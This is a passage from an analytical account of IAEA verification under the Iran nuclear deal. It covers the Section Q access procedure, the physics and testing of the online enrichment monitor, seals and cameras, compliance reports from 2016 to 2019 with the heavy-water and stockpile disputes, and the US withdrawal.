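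Work without nuclear material is much easier to hide. Hibbs and Persbo accepted that Iran could remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges and leave nothing for a swab to pick up. The Belfer chapter cites Lavisan-Shian, where governments suspected research on centrifuges and weapons. In 2004 Iran bulldozed the site and put a garden and a playground there before admitting inspectors. The inspectors found no nuclear traces, but they couldn't tell whether Iran had removed the evidence or there had never been any. Bulldozing does attract attention, though, and according to the Belfer chapter, intelligence agencies could be expected to watch any site closely while a request was pending.

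NIAC claimed that experts unanimously believed 24 days was short enough, but it was referring to the production of weapons material. It argued that secret design work would matter little, because it would not shorten the year Iran needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* argued instead that weapons design was the most useful thing Iran could work on in secret, because Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and could expand its plants after 15 years.

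NIAC's argument is good for the early years, when a finished design would have been little use without material. It gets weaker as the limits expire, because engineers would still have the design when Iran was free to enrich more. The access procedure would also lapse after 15 years.

Inspections under Section Q also depended on someone knowing where to look. The Bipartisan Policy Center worried about a separate programme, using smuggled uranium and parts, that would never show up as a shortage at declared sites. According to the Belfer report, this was very unlikely as long as Western intelligence remained good, but a government might not share what it knew with the IAEA. It might want to protect a source, or prefer to watch or sabotage the site.

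### What the IAEA had to disclose

The Bipartisan Policy Center also objected that the IAEA had to show its evidence to the country it suspected. Inspectors often want to visit a site because they lack evidence, and much of the evidence they do have comes from intelligence services, which might stop sharing it if Iran would see it. Since a refusal by Iran could end the deal, the Center expected the IAEA to avoid pressing for a visit on a weak lead.

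Defenders compared Section Q with the older rules:

| Route | How it starts | Deadline for settling a refusal | Who takes up a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection, under the safeguards agreement | The Director General decides that he needs access to check Iran's declarations | None | The Board of Governors |
| Complementary access, under the Additional Protocol | The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases | None | The Board of Governors |
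| Section Q | The IAEA presents its concern, then requests access in writing | 24 days from the request | The Joint Commission |

Section Q added to the older routes for inspecting sites. The IAEA could still ask for access at a day's notice under the Additional Protocol and keep Section Q in reserve. The protocol also entitled Iran to a chance to explain, so the IAEA's duty to reveal a suspicion was not new. But the protocol lets the IAEA skip that stage if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and Section Q has no such exception. The critics were right that Section Q gave Iran a warning, but Iran had never accepted the unrestricted access they preferred.

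Only the IAEA could start the procedure. Alterman thought commentators had given this too little attention, since a government with good evidence still had to persuade the Director General. Governments had some influence over him because they sit on the Board, which appoints him, and the six powers together paid nearly half of the IAEA's budget. But using money or votes to obtain an inspection would have damaged the reputation for independence that made the IAEA's findings useful.

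### Military sites and sovereign rights

Paragraph 74 required the IAEA to make its requests in good faith, "with due observance of the sovereign rights of Iran", and to keep them to the minimum necessary. They could not be aimed at "interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". This wording restricts the purpose of a request but does not exempt any type of place. The Belfer chapter and the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the procedure covered military sites. Nothing in the five paragraphs supports Alterman's claim that the procedure shut inspectors out of whatever Iran considered military.

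Iranian leaders nevertheless repeatedly declared their bases off limits, saying that what inspectors saw there could reach American and Israeli intelligence. *Iran rejects US demand for inspection of military sites* (Majidyar, 2018) reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in January 2018 that nobody would give the IAEA access to military sites and that the deal did not provide for it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2018), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, replied that Iran's position contradicted both the deal and its safeguards agreement. It cited decisions by IAEA member states in the early 1990s that the agency must also check for undeclared material. Amano took a similar view of his powers, saying that the IAEA did not distinguish between civilian and military sites, according to the Middle East Institute.

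The dispute had practical consequences because the deal banned work on weapons design as well as limiting enrichment. Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, argued that the IAEA could not check that ban without visiting military sites. Section Q covered any activity inconsistent with the deal, so the IAEA could use it to ask to visit a military site, but only if it suspected such work at that particular site.

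### Whether the IAEA ever used it

In August 2017, after visiting the IAEA in Vienna, Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, publicly complained that inspectors had not been to numerous undeclared sites. Iran called her demand "merely a dream". Officials who attended her meetings said she had neither named a site nor offered new intelligence, according to Arab News' *US demands Iran’s ‘undeclared nuclear sites’ to be inspected* (2017). The IAEA had not visited a military site since the deal took effect, and one of its officials said it had "no reason to ask". Amano's visit to Parchin had taken place before the deal's inspection rules applied, and the access procedure was still untested.

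IAEA officials said that they needed credible information, which they would check themselves, and that they would not visit a base to send a political signal. One of them added that the Trump administration would bring down the deal if it wanted to, and that the IAEA did not want to give it an excuse. The Arms Control Association's *Haley Visits Vienna to Discuss Iran Deal Verification* raised a similar concern, that Trump might provoke Iran into refusing access and use the refusal against the deal. The official's remark somewhat supports the Bipartisan Policy Center's prediction that the high stakes would make inspectors cautious, though in this case Washington had given them no lead to investigate.

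The procedure went unused, but this does not show that it failed. According to the conflict research group Crisis Group, Amano told the Security Council that his inspectors had been to every place they needed to visit. The Additional Protocol may have been enough, perhaps because Iran knew that the IAEA could invoke the 24-day deadline. But the record would look the same if the IAEA had avoided requests that it expected Iran to refuse. Vaez writes in *The Iran Nuclear Deal* that in early 2018 American and European negotiators seemed to agree that governments should promptly pass on intelligence about suspicious sites and that the access rules needed rigorous enforcement. The United States left the deal before anyone could test either proposal.

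The best opportunity to use Section Q came in January 2020, when Iran refused the IAEA access to two undeclared locations. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) states that the requests were based on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol and were "not related to" the monitoring of the deal. The dispute therefore concerned obligations that did not depend on the deal's survival, and it stayed out of the Joint Commission, where the Europeans no longer had the five votes needed for a decision. There is no evidence that the vote count influenced the IAEA.

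The case also bears on the argument about disclosure, because the IAEA sent Iran detailed information with its first questions even though it was not using Section Q. It then waited about five months without an answer before asking for access. Kamalvandi (2020) dismissed the evidence as fabricated and said that Israel claimed to have obtained it by espionage. Without a 24-day limit, Iran refused access until 26 August, seven months after the request. It then agreed to admit the inspectors and described the access as voluntary.

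## 2016: the monitoring equipment and what it measured

Inspectors did not need Section Q to visit the sites Iran had declared, and between visits the IAEA relied on equipment that Iran had let it install. One instrument, the online enrichment monitor, was new. According to the IAEA, it was in place at Natanz before the deal took effect on 16 January 2016, so that inspectors could check around the clock that Iran was not enriching uranium above 3.67%. The rest was mainly seals and cameras, which the IAEA had used for decades but under the deal also used to monitor ore, centrifuge parts and stored machines.

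### Measuring enrichment through a pipe wall

An enrichment level is a ratio, so the monitor has to measure both the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe and the total amount of uranium.

When an atom of uranium-235 decays, it often emits a gamma ray with an energy of 186 thousand electronvolts (keV). Enough of these gamma rays pass through steel for a detector to count them from outside the pipe. The detector contains a sodium iodide crystal that flashes when a gamma ray hits it. The brightness of the flash depends on the gamma ray's energy, so the electronics can pick out the gamma rays near 186 keV. Uranium-238 emits none at that energy, so the count from the gas depends only on uranium-235.

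Sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which together give its density. The pressure is low, around 40 torr, or about a twentieth of normal atmospheric pressure. At room temperature, a cubic metre of uranium hexafluoride at 40 torr weighs about 0.76 kg. The enrichment level is then

E = K × R / ρ

where E is the enrichment in percent, R is the number of gamma rays counted per second from the gas, ρ is the density of the gas in kilograms per cubic metre, and K is a constant found by calibration.

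If K is 0.295, the density is 0.8 and the detector counts 10 gamma rays a second from the gas, the formula gives an enrichment level of 3.7%. If the count rises by 36%, to 13.6, while the pressure and temperature stay the same, the enrichment level has risen to 5.0%. If the density has also risen by 36% because there is more gas in the pipe, the level is still 3.7%.

### Background and deposits

The detector also picks up gamma rays from elsewhere in the building and from solid uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe. This background must be subtracted before the formula works. In the laboratory tests described below, it was about 11.8 counts a second. With that background, a 36% rise in enrichment in the example above would raise the total count by only 17%, from 21.8 to 25.4 counts a second.

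The monitor calculates the background from the pressure changes that occur whenever operators connect or disconnect a cylinder. Suppose it records 16.8 counts a second at a density of 0.4 and 21.8 at a density of 0.8. The extra gas added 5 counts a second, so the first 0.4 must also have contributed 5, and an empty pipe would give 11.8. The software fits a straight line through many such readings. The line's value at zero density is the background, and its slope is proportional to the enrichment level.

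Deposits on the pipe wall are the hardest part of the background to correct for. Ely, Chadwick and colleagues (2023), in *A Next Generation On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype*, explain that the deposits emit the same gamma rays as the gas, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two directly. The straight-line method still works if the pressure varies, because the deposits contribute the same count at any pressure. Smith, Jarman and colleagues, in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, used simulated data to study what happens when the pressure changes are weak or the background shifts.

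When the pressure barely changes, the software can calculate the background from a single reading if someone supplies the true enrichment level. The designers suggested using the level the operator has declared, but a reading calibrated this way cannot verify that declaration. If an operator declared 3.67% while enriching to 5%, the software would treat the extra counts as background and show 3.67%. It would still show later changes in enrichment. The IAEA continued to send some samples from Natanz to its laboratories, and a sample taken on the day of calibration would provide an enrichment level that doesn't depend on the declaration.

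The constant K also depends on the size and material of the pipe. March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues (2009), in *Benchmark Gamma Spectroscopy Measurements of UF6 in an Aluminum Pipe*, calibrated a similar detector on aluminium pipes four and eight inches wide and found calibration factors that differed by more than two to one. So a constant measured in the laboratory is valid only for the type of pipe used there.

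### Where the monitor sits

In a centrifuge plant, gas leaves the cascades at a pressure of a few torr, and a pump raises it to about 40 torr before it goes to the cylinders. The IAEA's earlier instrument, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), measured each cascade on the low-pressure side of the pump, while the new monitor is on the high-pressure side.

The main advantage is a stronger signal. In the example above, gas enriched to 3.67% would give about one count a second at 4 torr, against a background of nearly 12. At 40 torr it would give about nine or ten. Plant operators are also less worried about secrecy on this side, so the IAEA can measure the pressure directly. The monitor is also easier to install and maintain because it sits outside the centrifuge halls, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016).

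The disadvantage is that several cascades share the pipe, as in the concept described in Smith and Lebrun's *Design, modeling and viability analysis of an online uranium Enrichment Monitor* (2011). An operator who meant to cheat by making 20% uranium in one cascade would draw that gas off before it reached the shared pipe, where the monitor would easily detect it. If ten cascades fed the pipe equally and the other nine stayed at 3.67%, for example, the mixture would be at 5.3%. *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, by Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner, acknowledged that the monitor would not directly detect a single cascade that an operator had isolated to make high enriched uranium. At Natanz, the IAEA had to rely on inspectors to notice the changed pipework, or on swab samples to pick up the particles. Its right to enter every part of the plant daily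 therefore helped cover a gap in what the instruments could detect.

### The Oak Ridge tests

*On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes two weeks of tests on the monitor's components in August 2014 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee. The researchers pumped uranium hexafluoride around a loop that included a section of narrow stainless-steel pipe. They used gas at five known enrichment levels, testing each at three to seven pressures between 6 and 57 torr. They recorded the detector's readings in 10-minute samples and averaged these over each period of constant pressure.

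They calculated K from the 4.62% gas, which they had measured at the most pressures, and used the other four enrichment levels as a check. The table applies their K for counts between 165 and 220 keV to the highest-pressure run at each level. The densities were calculated from the pressures at about 23 °C.

| Known enrichment | Pressure (torr) | Density (kg/m³) | Net counts per second | Calculated enrichment |
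|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% | 48.5 | 0.92 | 2.15 | 0.69% |
| 2.97% | 42.5 | 0.81 | 8.03 | 2.9% |
| 4.62% | 45.6 | 0.87 | 13.8 | 4.7% |
| 6.0% | 57.0 | 1.09 | 20.7 | 5.6% |
| 93.7% | 14.9 | 0.28 | 90.6 | 94% |

The formula holds over a range of more than a hundredfold, with errors of a few percent of the reading. The worst result is the 6.0% run, which comes out about 7% too low. Another of the team's methods, which first subtracts the background under the 186 keV peak, gives 6.0% for the same run, so the error depends partly on how the software separates gas from background. Across the several methods the team tried, the uncertainty in K ranged from 1.3% to 2.6%.

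The close match at 93.7% is partly luck. The pressure readings were uncertain by about 1 torr, which is 2% of a 45 torr reading but 16% of the 6.3 torr reading in the lowest-pressure run. One method gives an impossible enrichment of 104% for that run. The researchers left the 93.7% data out of their main comparison because of this uncertainty and because its very high counts would have dominated the fit. Recognising weapons-grade uranium would not require such a close match, though.

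In a 10-minute sample of gas at 4.62% enrichment and 45.6 torr, the detector would count about 8,300 gamma rays from the gas and 7,100 from the background. Random variation in these counts also produces an error of about 1.5%, which shrinks as the software averages more samples. In a computer simulation of 100 hours at 5% enrichment with a shifting background, the average reading was between 4.98% and 5.01%.

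The laboratory conditions were easier than those in a working plant. The team reported "a number of unexpected mishaps" and analysed only the data it considered good. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* describes an industry trial by Los Alamos National Laboratory and the European enrichment company URENCO, in which a related instrument was normally accurate to better than 1% of the reading.

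The monitor had to distinguish uranium enriched to 3.67%, the deal's limit, from uranium enriched further. At this level, an error of 5% of the reading is about 0.2 percentage points, so a brief reading of 3.8% would prove little, but a reading of 5% would clearly show enrichment above the limit.

### Who built it, and what it replaced

American government laboratories did most of the design work. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *OLEM* (2016), the technology began as a way to monitor an agreement under which the United States and Russia diluted high enriched uranium. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos then developed the monitor with help from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and transferred it to the IAEA. The IAEA had been working on the concept since at least 2011 and took part in field trials of prototypes. *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and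 colleagues, 2014) described one such trial in October 2014, nine months before the deal.

The IAEA built the field version, adding its standard protection for the hardware and the data. The deal made the work more urgent, and the agency first put the monitor into service at Natanz. Iran's rules in effect kept out American inspectors, but it accepted an instrument based on American prototypes. It probably helped that the IAEA had built, installed and sealed the instrument itself.

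The earlier CEMO instrument could not have done this job because it was designed only to show whether a cascade was making high enriched uranium, which starts at 20%. Iran could have enriched to 5% or 15% without triggering it, though either would have broken the deal.

Laboratories can measure any enrichment level, and more precisely than the monitor. Inspectors took gas samples from the plant and shipped them to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria, a process that took three weeks or longer, mostly because of the shipping. A sample also shows only the gas present when the inspector took it.

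The value of the time saved depended on the deal's limits on centrifuges and stockpile. Under those limits, a three-week delay would have used up about 6% of the one-year breakout time. With the centrifuges and stockpile of May 2015, the same delay would have used up nearly a third of a shorter breakout time. The monitor was therefore less urgent while Iran kept to the limits. Its more lasting benefit was to close the gaps between samples, when Iran could have briefly enriched to a higher level. The IAEA also expected it to save money by reducing the number of samples.

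The monitor measures the level of enrichment but not the amount of uranium produced. To calculate the amount, the IAEA would also have to weigh the cylinders. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* estimates that a large modern plant might need up to 24 monitors to cover the gas going in, the enriched product and the waste. At Natanz the IAEA checked the 300 kg stockpile limit separately.

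Ely and colleagues have since built a smaller prototype that measures the gas and the deposits separately and in real time. PNNL (2026) reported on a test of the prototype at a site in the United Kingdom.

### From ore to centrifuges

The monitor at Natanz gave no information about uranium that never went there, so the deal extended monitoring to the things any enrichment plant needs, as set out in EEAS's *Annex I*.

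Monitoring began with uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore. For 25 years, the IAEA would check, partly with seals and cameras, that all of it went to the conversion plant at Esfahan, where Iran turned it into gas.

The 20-year count of centrifuge parts covered rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between them). The machines under seal and camera surveillance included flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, and filament-winding machines, which make tubes from fibre. World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA* quotes Amano as saying permanent cameras and other sensors also covered the places where Iran manufactured and tested centrifuges.

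Iran stored its surplus centrifuges, with their pipework and electrical equipment, in an unused hall of the main plant at Natanz. Reinstalling them would have been the fastest way to expand enrichment, so the IAEA monitored the hall continuously. Iran could take out a machine only to replace one that had failed, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure first. Machines and pipework from Fordow went into the same hall.

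The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz. This simplified the inspectors' job, because enrichment anywhere else would have been a breach, whatever its purpose or level.

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued on 26 February 2016, reports that Iran had resumed enrichment at Natanz on 23 January and had not enriched uranium above 3.67%. The surplus centrifuges were still in storage. Iran had made some new rotor tubes and bellows, which the IAEA had verified, and said on 22 February that it had stopped making rotor tubes. Inspectors would check that claim on their next visit. The report gives the IAEA's conclusions but not the readings behind them.

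### What a secret plant would have needed

To get around the monitoring, Iran would have had to build a second supply chain. By a rough calculation, producing 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90% would take about six tonnes of natural uranium, if the plant left 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. Finishing within a year would take about 6,000 of Iran's basic IR-1 centrifuges, or fewer of a more powerful type.

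| Stage | What the IAEA monitored | What a secret plant would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate | Production, stocks and delivery to Esfahan | About six tonnes of uranium from a hidden mine or secret import |
| Conversion to gas | The declared plant and its material | A hidden conversion plant |
| Centrifuge parts | Declared rotors and bellows, and the machines that make them | Thousands of rotors made on undeclared machines or bought abroad |
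| Enrichment | Natanz and Fordow, with daily access | A hidden building with power for thousands of centrifuges |

Iran could not easily have supplied any of these stages from the declared programme, because something would then have gone missing from a monitored stock. If each of the four stages had an independent 50% chance of exposing the plant, the overall chance of exposure would have been about 94%.

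It is doubtful, however, that the layers are independent. A foreign supplier of uranium hexafluoride could have let Iran skip both the ore and conversion stages, and a supplier of finished centrifuges could have let it skip the workshops. A programme with good enough security to hide one stage might also have hidden the others. The 94% is better read as an illustration of how the layers combine than as an estimate.

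The system also had to start from a baseline that Iran supplied. The IAEA's February report describes the monitoring of ore concentrate "reported by Iran" and of "declared" rotors. Inspectors could check that the declared rotors existed and that nobody had removed any, but counting them could not show that Iran had declared every rotor it had made. The IAEA had no regular access to the workshops between 2006 and 2013, so if Iran had put rotors aside in those years, only other evidence, such as purchase records, swabs or intelligence, could have revealed them.

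None of the equipment could detect activity at a place the IAEA did not know about, except indirectly when something went missing from a monitored one. It was also no use for checking the ban on weapons design, because such work need not involve uranium.

### Seals and cameras

An inspector has to examine an ordinary seal in person, and the seal does not record when someone opened it. An electronic seal typically passes light through a loop of optical fibre. Opening the container interrupts the light, and the seal records the event. Annex I allowed the IAEA to use seals that transmitted their status to inspectors elsewhere on the same site, so inspectors did not have to walk to each one.

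The agency placed about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on nuclear material and equipment in Iran. According to the IAEA, its cameras there took hundreds of thousands of images a day in 2018, about half of all the images it collected worldwide. The volume was a problem. At one second per image, a person would need 56 hours to look at one day's output of 200,000 images. The images are easier to use when other evidence, such as a broken seal or a miscount, shows inspectors which camera and which hour to check.

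Seals and cameras also make up for each other's limitations. A camera may fail or have its view blocked, and a seal can't show who opened a container or what they took. If both are working, inspectors can check an unexplained event on one against the record of the other.

### Protecting the data

Iran controlled the buildings where the instruments stood, so the IAEA had to assume that someone might interfere with them. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) says that unattended equipment must work without failure for as long as inspectors are away, for example three months. Its data must also be authentic, which means that inspectors can recognise falsified data. Before the equipment went to Iran, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn made the stronger claim that the IAEA's camera images and electronic seals could not be faked.

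At Natanz, the IAEA put the parts of the enrichment monitor in sealed boxes and connected them with special tubing, using a paint that would show any attempt to open or alter them. Cables ran to a computer in a cabinet on the site, also under IAEA seal, which calculated the results, stored them and transmitted them in encrypted form. The monitor could run on batteries, so a power cut, whether accidental or deliberate, would not immediately stop it recording.

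Encryption protects a reading only after an instrument has made it, so an operator could cheat more subtly by feeding the instrument a false pressure. Because the formula divides by the density, a pressure reading 36% too high would make gas at 5% enrichment look like gas at 3.67%. The Oak Ridge team's design allowed for either a separate IAEA pressure sensor or a device attached to one of the operator's own gauges. The separate sensor is safer, because an operator could adjust his own gauge. Younkin and colleagues therefore treated authenticating the pressure data as a separate design problem.

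Under Annex I, Iran would help to collect the recordings automatically and send them to the IAEA's "working space in individual nuclear sites", so the data did not go straight to Vienna. The IAEA's *Bulletin* of June 2016 reports that "remote surveillance systems" were transmitting 25% more images and data to the agency each day than before the deal took effect. Both descriptions can be true if the systems transmitted data from the instruments to the agency's offices on the sites, where inspectors collected it.

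This arrangement probably caused little delay while inspectors were at Natanz every day. They would have seen a reading of 5% within a day, far sooner than a laboratory could have reported it. But although the equipment measured enrichment in real time, inspectors saw the readings only when they visited, and the recordings stayed in Iran until an inspector retrieved them. The seals would have revealed tampering, but they could not stop Iran from refusing to hand over the recordings or from taking the instruments down, as it later did.

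## 2016–2019: inspectors confirm compliance and the United States leaves

In the 90 days before the deal took effect, Iran dismantled equipment while IAEA inspectors watched. It shipped 11 tonnes of low enriched uranium materials to Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. Its technicians filled the openings of the Arak reactor vessel with concrete and injected epoxy resin into the pipework of a test cascade at Natanz. On 16 January 2016, Implementation Day, Amano sent the Board and the Security Council a five-page report in which the IAEA confirmed each step under 11 headings listed in the deal.

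When the Council received that report, seven of its earlier resolutions on Iran ended without another vote. The EU and the United States lifted their own sanctions the same day. On 17 January the Council announced that it had removed Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank whose assets had been frozen since 2007, from its sanctions list. The IAEA's Board also dropped its earlier resolutions on Iran.

Iran would get no sanctions relief until inspectors confirmed its work, so it had a strong incentive to move quickly and let them see the results. The quarterly reports that followed triggered no automatic consequences.

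### Inspectors, visits and money

In March 2018 Amano said that his inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013. That averages about eight inspectors in the country each day. They covered 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations, according to the IAEA's *Bulletin*. They had made more than 60 short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol since Implementation Day, about one every two weeks, and entered more than 190 buildings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*.

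The IAEA estimated that applying the protocol and checking the deal's limits would cost €9.2 million a year, on top of ordinary inspections. At first it covered this extra cost entirely from voluntary contributions. Over the next two years it moved part of the cost to its regular budget, which all member states must pay into.

| Year | Estimated cost | From voluntary contributions | From the regular budget |
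|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 16 January) | €8.8 million | €8.8 million | none |
| 2017 | €9.2 million | €6.2 million | €3.0 million |
| 2018 | €9.2 million | €5.1 million | €4.1 million |

The Board had authorised the work "subject to the availability of funds", so a shortage of donations could have stopped it, but that never came close to happening. The IAEA spent €8.5 million in 2016, and by February 2017 member states had pledged €13.7 million. A week after the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2018, the agency had €6.1 million in hand, more than it needed for the rest of that year.

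### What the inspectors found

The main findings hardly changed from one quarter to the next. Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed in the main plant at Natanz, did not enrich above 3.67%, and kept no nuclear material at Fordow. Its stockpile of enriched uranium was 101.7 kg in February 2017, 109.5 kg in February 2018 and 123.9 kg in May 2018, below the limit equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium.

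The IAEA's routine work also covered smaller matters. In February 2017 it reported that Iran had taken 124 centrifuges out of monitored storage to replace failed ones. In January 2018 it asked Iran about plans for nuclear-powered ships and pointed out that modified Code 3.1 would apply to any new facility. Iran replied in April that no facility would be involved for the first five years.

The IAEA's May 2018 report also included a mild complaint. Inspectors had visited every place they needed to under the Additional Protocol, but the agency said "timely and proactive cooperation by Iran" would make such visits easier and increase confidence.

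### Two overruns of the heavy-water limit

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The original design of the Arak reactor would have used it. The deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water to 130 tonnes, and Iran exceeded this limit twice in 2016.

The first time was on 17 February, when the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes. Inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export a few days earlier, and these had left the country by 24 February.

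The second overrun was smaller but took longer to resolve. On 25 October inspectors found 130.0 tonnes. The plant was still running, and on 2 November Amano raised his concern with Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief. By 8 November the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Iran then offered to export five tonnes, and on 12 November added another six. According to the IAEA, the 11 tonnes left Iran on 19 November, and inspectors verified them at their destination on 6 December.

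At 19 or 20 tonnes a year, roughly the rate at which the stock grew that winter, the original five tonnes would have kept Iran under the limit for only about three months, while the larger shipment was enough for about seven.

The IAEA reported the weight of the heavy water and cited the relevant paragraph of the deal, but did not call either overrun a breach. No participant is known to have opened a formal dispute. An overrun of less than 1% was hardly worth one, since Iran had no working heavy-water reactor of any size. The overruns showed that Iran would respond to a measurement when the remedy was easy.

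Critics were less satisfied with where the heavy water went. The 11 tonnes went to Oman, according to a summary of Murphy's (2017) Reuters report, *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*. Iran had sent heavy water there before, and Lincy and Milhollin (2017) objected in *Iran's Nuclear Veil* that it remained under Iranian control. A Joint Commission (2016) decision had approved Iran's plan to move its excess out of the country before Implementation Day. The inspectors could verify that the heavy water was in Oman, but the Commission had to decide whether storage there was good enough.

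### What counted towards the 300 kg

The Commission's decisions mattered more for uranium. When Amano confirmed on Implementation Day that Iran held no more than 300 kg of hexafluoride or its equivalent, he was applying a definition that the Commission had just narrowed to exclude low-enriched uranium in certain solid, liquid and sludge waste. The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) gives no figure for the excluded amount, but cites a senior official who said that Iran would have exceeded the limit without the exclusion.

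A second question concerned a plant at Esfahan that turned enriched uranium gas into oxide powder. Some uranium always sticks to the equipment in such a plant. In early 2016 Iran said it could recover 20 to 40 kg, and the IAEA counted this towards the stockpile. In August the agency asked Iran to reassess the amount in the equipment. In February 2017 Iran revised its estimate to 99.9 kg, which was consistent with the agency's own.

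The Joint Commission (2017) decided how to treat the uranium left in Iran's processing equipment. Iran would run depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, through the equipment until what came out was no more enriched than natural uranium. During this process, for up to 120 days, the uranium in the equipment would not count toward the limit on Iran's enriched uranium. Once the IAEA had verified the result, the remaining uranium would be considered "unrecoverable" and would still not count, provided that for 15 years Iran built no facility able to recover it. In *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, Albright doubted that the uranium would mix completely.

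If the 99.9 kg had counted, Iran's stock in February 2017 would have been 201.6 kg, 1.2 kg below the limit. Even a small amount of uranium in the exempted waste would then have put Iran over it. So on a strict reading of the deal, Iran may well have exceeded the limit at some point.

The 99.9 kg had little military significance. At 3.67% enrichment, it contained about 3.7 kg of uranium-235, roughly a seventh of a significant quantity, and Iran would have had to extract it from the pipes. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* conceded that the exemptions seemed minor and objected mainly to their secrecy. Outsiders learned of them only in September 2016, when Albright's institute published its report. In December the IAEA released eight of the Commission's documents, four of which, according to the Washington Institute, approved concessions that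 went beyond the deal.

The secrecy also caused a problem for the IAEA. Its inspectors could measure uranium accurately and report honestly that Iran was under the limit, but nobody outside the Commission could check that report without knowing what the states had agreed to leave out.

### The dispute over shorter reports

Before the deal, the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran were usually more than 20 pages long, with technical annexes. The first one after Implementation Day was seven pages, although the agency was collecting more information than before. Lincy and Milhollin compared the reports and found that the IAEA had stopped publishing how much enriched gas Iran was making, how many of its centrifuges were running and which sites inspectors had visited. It also stopped giving the size of the stockpile and wrote only that Iran had not exceeded the limit.

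Amano defended the change in a November 2017 speech at Harvard, *IAEA Director General on Iran Nuclear Deal*. He said the IAEA must keep what states tell it confidential because they would otherwise stop reporting, but the Director General may disclose details to the Board if he is concerned about a violation. He argued that detailed reports were justified until 2016 because Iran had been violating Security Council resolutions, but those resolutions no longer applied.

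Lincy and Milhollin had already answered this argument. They argued that Resolution 2231 requests regular updates from the IAEA but doesn't specify their content, so the agency had chosen to report less and could choose to report more. They were right about the text, but Amano's caution is understandable because Iran had accepted the Additional Protocol voluntarily and could withdraw from it.

The February 2017 report was the first to give the size of the stockpile and its chemical forms. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*, Amano attributed the change to "clarifications" by the Joint Commission. The deal's participants therefore had considerable influence over what their verifier published. *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, from Albright's institute, still called the lack of information a "serious shortcoming" and asked for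 the total inventory, including the part that did not count toward the deal's limit.

The later reports still left out a lot. Between 12 February and 14 May 2018, Iran's stockpile grew by 14.4 kg. In that time, 5,060 IR-1s running continuously at 0.9 separative work units a year each could have made more than 200 kg of 3.67% uranium. Iran may have run the plant well below capacity, or diluted or exported most of its output. The deal allowed all of these, and the inspectors presumably knew what had happened, but readers could not tell from the reports.

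### The United States leaves

A 2015 US law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was carrying out the deal and whether the sanctions relief was proportionate and vital to US security. President Trump certified both points twice in 2017. On 13 October he refused to certify them again, saying the relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Inspectors could supply evidence only on whether Iran was carrying out the deal.

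On 30 April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. This "nuclear archive" described a project called Amad, under which Iran had worked on designing and building nuclear warheads until 2003. Netanyahu said it proved that Iran had lied about never seeking a weapon.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May. He called the limits' expiry dates "totally unacceptable" and argued that Iran could come close to a weapon even if it fully complied. He also objected that the deal did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups in the region, or give inspectors an unqualified right to enter military sites. He cited the archive as proof that Iran's promise of a peaceful programme was a lie, but he did not claim that Iran had violated the deal, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant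 verification gain’* (2018).

The next day Amano (2018), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear-related commitments.

### Did verification work?

On one reading, the IAEA did its job and the United States left for other reasons. Most of the American objections support this view. The United States objected that the limits would expire in 2031 and that the negotiators had left out missiles and regional policy. Better instruments or more inspectors would not have resolved any of these complaints.

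Critics could reply that the IAEA was counting centrifuges and weighing uranium at declared sites while the real danger lay in Iran's intentions and in what it might be hiding. The archive partly supported this argument. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, but the files were far more detailed than anything Iran had told the agency, and they contradicted Iran's denials. Iran had also kept the files, which would have made it easier to resume the work.

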